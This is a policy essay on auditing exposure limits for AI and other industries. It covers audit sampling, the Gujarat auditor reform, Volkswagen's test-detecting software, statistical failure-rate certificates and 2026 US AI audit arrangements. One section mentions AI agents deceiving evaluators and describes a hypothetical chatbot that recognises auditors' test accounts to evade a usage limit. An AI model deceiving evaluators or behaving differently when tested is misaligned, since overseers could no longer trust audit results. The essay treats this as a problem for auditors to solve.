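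In the robotaxi example, one car in six is unauthorised. An inspector who stopped 20 of the company's cars at random on the street would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. The penalty needed to deter the company would then fall from $80 million to about $21 million.

If the inspector instead picks 20 cars from a list that the company supplies, the company will list only the 2,500 permitted cars. Then *q* is zero, and the inspector finds nothing however many cars he or she checks. Altering some of the records works nearly as well. If a chatbot company deletes nine out of ten conversations that ran past a child's time limit, it can cut *q* from 1% to about 0.1%. The chance that 300 checks find a violation then drops from 95% to 26%.

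An auditor therefore needs to draw the sample from something the company doesn't control, such as cars on the street, payments at a bank or screen-time records on customers' phones. Where only the company has records, it could send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log before it learns which entries the auditor will read. The regulator could then detect any later change to the log. The fingerprint wouldn't help detect entries that were false when the company wrote them.

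Random checks are also unlikely to find a single very dangerous user. If a developer has approved 100,000 accounts for a restricted model and one belongs to a ransomware gang, checking 300 accounts at random has a 0.3% chance of including it. The auditor would do better to look for suspicious accounts and test the identity checks with false applications.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

An auditor can take a perfect sample and still lie about the results. Many auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act already did business with the platforms they audited. The best evidence on how such ties affect audits comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

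Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire a certified auditor every year to measure what they release into air and water. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

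Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for two years of reformed audits. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
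3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported that a plant met the standard 29% of the time. They tended to report readings just below the legal limit, which would attract less attention than very low ones. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

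Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with reformed audits. This suggests that incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. That is modest compared with the differences between plants, but most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the standard. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if the likely penalties outweighed the cost of doing so, which is the deterrence condition. Better audits raised the chance of detection, and the plants that already faced severe penalties responded most.

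Because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, the experiment cannot show which part produced the results. The parts probably depend on one another, since repeat checks achieve less if a plant can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and random assignment achieves less if the auditor can take a bribe without anyone repeating the measurements.

European regulators could copy much of Gujarat's approach for the yearly audits of large online services. It would be harder to apply to frontier AI developers. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, but only a handful of specialist organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. Random assignment would make less difference with so few evaluators, because they will keep meeting the same few developers.

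Repeat checks also need a quantity that a second team can count again and compare, such as users, cars or payments. Competent teams may disagree about whether a developer has "adequately" reduced a risk, so paying auditors for accuracy on that question would mean paying them to agree. The Gujarat reform therefore suits audits of exposure better than audits of overall safety.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

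Plants in Gujarat knew the date of the auditor's visit, so they could run their filters that day and turn them off the next. Volkswagen automated this kind of evasion. In September 2015 the American environmental regulator accused the company of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signals such as steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

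The laboratory measurements were accurate, and repeating them would have given the same result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Volkswagen later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. The prospect of such a large penalty had not deterred the company, presumably because those responsible thought they were unlikely to be caught.

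An AI company could evade an exposure limit in a similar way. A chatbot service might recognise an auditor's test accounts, perhaps because they are new and have no contacts, and end their sessions at the limit while letting real teenagers continue. Auditors could instead measure use on the phones of ordinary families, which would be the equivalent of a road test.

A further problem with testing the model itself is that it may behave differently under test, even if no one designed it to. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* mentions reports in 2026 of AI agents deceiving their evaluators. Even without deception, a test result may not carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside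 the test settings.

An advantage of counting exposure is that a model cannot easily hide how many cars are on a street or how much money has left a bank account, whereas it can hide an ability from a tester.

### What a statistical certificate shows

Some engineers hope to replace vague findings of safety with a certified failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a certificate based on two numbers that a public authority would set in advance. One is the highest acceptable probability of failure. The other defines the range of inputs the certificate covers, such as photographs of pedestrians with a certain amount of glare.

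The developer or an outside body then tests the system:

1. It draws a random sample of inputs that the system classifies correctly.
2. It alters each one many times at random, within the agreed range.
3. From the confidence the system gives to wrong answers, it estimates how often an alteration would cause a mistake.
4. It averages the estimates and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than the limit.

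The test requires no access to the system's internals, and a second tester can repeat it, so the certificate is much easier to challenge than a document describing how carefully the developer worked. The certificate also complements an exposure limit because it supplies the probability of harm per use. If a certificate showed that a chatbot gave dangerous advice in no more than 1 in 10,000 conversations, a cap of 5 million conversations a month would keep the expected number of dangerous conversations to at most 500 a month. Without the cap, that number could double if usage doubled, and the certificate would still be valid.

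The size of the sample is a serious obstacle. Levy and Perl use a cautious statistical rule called Hoeffding's inequality for the margin. Even if no alteration ever causes a mistake, it requires:

sample size = ln(1 ÷ accepted chance of a wrong pass) ÷ (2 × limit²)

With a limit of 1% and a 1% chance of a wrong pass, the tester needs about 23,000 inputs, which is practical. The main example, though, is a car's automatic emergency brake, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours borrowed from aviation. If that is treated as one failure in a billion images, the formula requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer testing a million images a second would take about 73,000 years.

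The simpler formula for random checks would require about 4.6 billion images with no failures. Even that figure assumes an hour of driving counts as one image, but a camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. Levy and Perl present the brake as a proof of concept and have not certified a real one. Their method looks useful for failure rates of around one in a hundred or one in a thousand, but not for one in a billion.

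A certificate also leaves out several things:

- It doesn't cover inputs outside the agreed range, such as heavy snow if the test included only glare.
- It stops applying if the conditions of use change, and the developer must repeat the test after a significant update.
- It measures random errors, not deliberate attacks.
- A random sample can miss a rare and narrow fault, even a catastrophic one.
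- A system that is slightly worse than the limit can pass by luck.

The last problem gets worse if developers can retake a test until they pass. A system with a 1% chance of wrongly passing one test has almost a 10% chance of wrongly passing at least one of ten independent tests. A regulator would therefore have to require developers to register every attempt.

The method also assumes that confidence scores follow a bell curve, which language models' scores often don't when testers add random typing errors to text. In one comparison, the method still came close, estimating 94.44% correct when the true figure was 94.61%. But that difference of 0.17 percentage points is larger than the failure rate a regulator might want to certify.

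### The first outside auditors of frontier AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: internal company controls, a company team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees both. The accord sets no limit on how widely anyone may use a model.

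The government and the companies agreed on dates in early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Their minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the companies have written the standards to audit against.

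According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. It doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what makes one independent, and companies need not publish audit results. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, says these gaps would let a firm help design a company's safety controls, agree to examine only some of them, and then issue a favourable report. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues for minimum qualifications and disclosure of business ties. Her firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from such rules, but the accord does leave this loophole open.

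Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* describes how a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States applied the committee's legal test to the pact. The test requires an agreement to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The companies state only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, so a company that doesn't adopt them breaks no promise.

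The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, adds that no threshold defines when a company has failed to keep its commitments, but it is more worried about how the government might use that vagueness. The administration has already imposed export controls on one leading AI company, and a senior member of its AI task force has said it would probably do so again if a company failed to "cooperate". A government can therefore impose a heavy penalty without defining a breach. Companies cannot appeal against an unwritten rule. The penalty is also a poor deterrent, because a company that cannot tell which conduct leads to it has little reason to change any particular conduct.

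In November, before the December deadline was set, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. Apollo, for instance, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

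That is much better access than an auditor gets from reading a list of controls. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and one of the four arrangements, Goodfire's, is closer to technical help than to an audit because its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. NPR reports that evaluators in general have less power than the companies and may have conflicts of interest.

#### What the states require

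Illinois has gone further than the accord. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits will check whether a company has followed its own published safety framework, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). A developer that promises little can therefore pass easily, as it can under California's SB 53.

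On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. SB 813 sets up a system for outside organisations to assess AI models. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says the system is voluntary and starts on 1 January.

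The registry could matter most for audits that another law requires. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that set minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute. If the final law kept that scope, it should cover the companion chatbot audits that Adam's Law requires every two years.

A registry also lets the state penalise auditors by suspending or removing them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) analyses the bill as amended on 16 June, which would have required a commission to set procedures for doing so. The commission would have considered conflicts of interest, false statements in reports and missing documentation. Gujarat's experience suggests that such a power achieves little by itself. Its regulator could already remove dishonest auditors,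 but it rarely had the repeat measurements needed to identify them.

The same analysis summarises a proposal from Anthropic that would let evaluators publish their criticisms, including complaints about how the developer had treated them, as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. The company could then no longer keep a bad report quiet by changing auditors.

#### How far this is from an established audit

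*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) compares AI audits with those in aerospace. Aerospace auditors are external and independent, follow a recognised standard, and leave a traceable record. They also test for a fault at the level where it would occur, so if two components might fail in combination, they test them together.

The accord provides for the first of these without defining it, and leaves the second to the companies. The third matters especially for exposure limits. An auditor cannot tell from one purchasing agent what 50 will do when a price jumps, so the auditor has to examine the fleet's total. Davis and colleagues found 58 publications, up to late 2024, on auditing AI as part of a larger system. Nearly two thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

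### The cases compared

The table compares the main cases. The limits in its last four rows differ in maturity. Access limits for dangerous models rest on developers' own policies, brokers' limits are law, the shared budget for purchasing agents exists only in simulation, and the compute cap is a proposal.

| Case | Unit | Who holds the meter | Evidence linking exposure to harm | Ceiling or trigger | Auditor | Sanction | Main way round |
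|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation at work (US) | Dose per worker per year | Employer, from a laboratory's badge readings | Strong at high doses, weak at low ones | Ceiling of 50 mSv | Government inspectors | Fine or loss of licence | Leaving the badge in a locker |
| Workplace risk (Britain) | Yearly chance of death per person | Employer, by estimate | Good for common accidents | Ceiling of 1 in 1,000 for workers, as policy | Government inspectors | Prosecution or an order to stop | Arguing that a safeguard costs too much |
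| Robotaxis without manual controls (US) | Vehicles made per year | Manufacturer | Crashes per mile, but few deaths to count | Ceiling of 2,500 | Federal regulator | Loss of the exemption | Certifying that the car needs no exemption |
| Children's chatbot use (California) | Hours per child on one service | Chatbot company | Weak, and mostly from adults | Ceiling of 2 hours a day, which parents can change | Outside auditor every two years | Up to $5,000 per child for negligence | A second account or another app |
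| Large online services (EU) | Monthly users | The service | None for the number itself | Trigger at 45 million | Firm that the service chooses and pays | Fine of up to 6% of turnover | Arguing that the service is outside the definition |
| Vetted access to hacking models | Exposure as a share of public access | Developer | Assumed, not measured | Proposed ceiling of 1.5% | None required by law | None for exceeding it | Stolen accounts or a stolen model |
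| Brokers' trading limits (US) | Dollars per customer and per firm | Broker | Direct, from trading losses | Ceiling that the broker sets | Broker's own review, and government inspectors | Rejected orders, and fines for weak controls | Spreading orders among brokers |
| Shared budget for purchasing agents | Dollars likely to be lost per period | Company's software | Estimated from past recoveries | Ceiling that the company sets | None | Refused orders | Labelling a risky action as a safe one |
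| Running compute (proposal) | Operations per second | Operator at first, later the chip | Weak, since a proxy stands in for capability | Ceiling of 10²⁰ | Proposed regulator | Chips stop without a licence | More efficient models and hidden clusters |

Unlike the others, trading limits, shared budgets and metered chips can block an action before it happens. A company whose software refuses an order gains nothing from trying to place it, so the size of the fine matters less. The main risk is then that the control itself doesn't work. Knight had a limit, but it wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders. An auditor could have discovered this in minutes by placing a test order above the limit. Such a test is better evidence than a signed statement that the control works.

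In several other rows, the main way to avoid the limit is legal, or at least arguably so, and a larger fine would not prevent it. A teenager who changes apps after two hours breaks no rule, and neither does the second app. A robotaxi maker can avoid the federal cap by keeping a steering wheel that nobody uses. Lawmakers can prevent this only by changing what they count, for example by adding up a child's hours across all chatbots or by capping driverless cars whatever their equipment. The first change would take away some of children's privacy, and the second would put Waymo's fleet of more than 3,000 cars under a limit written for a few experimental vehicles.
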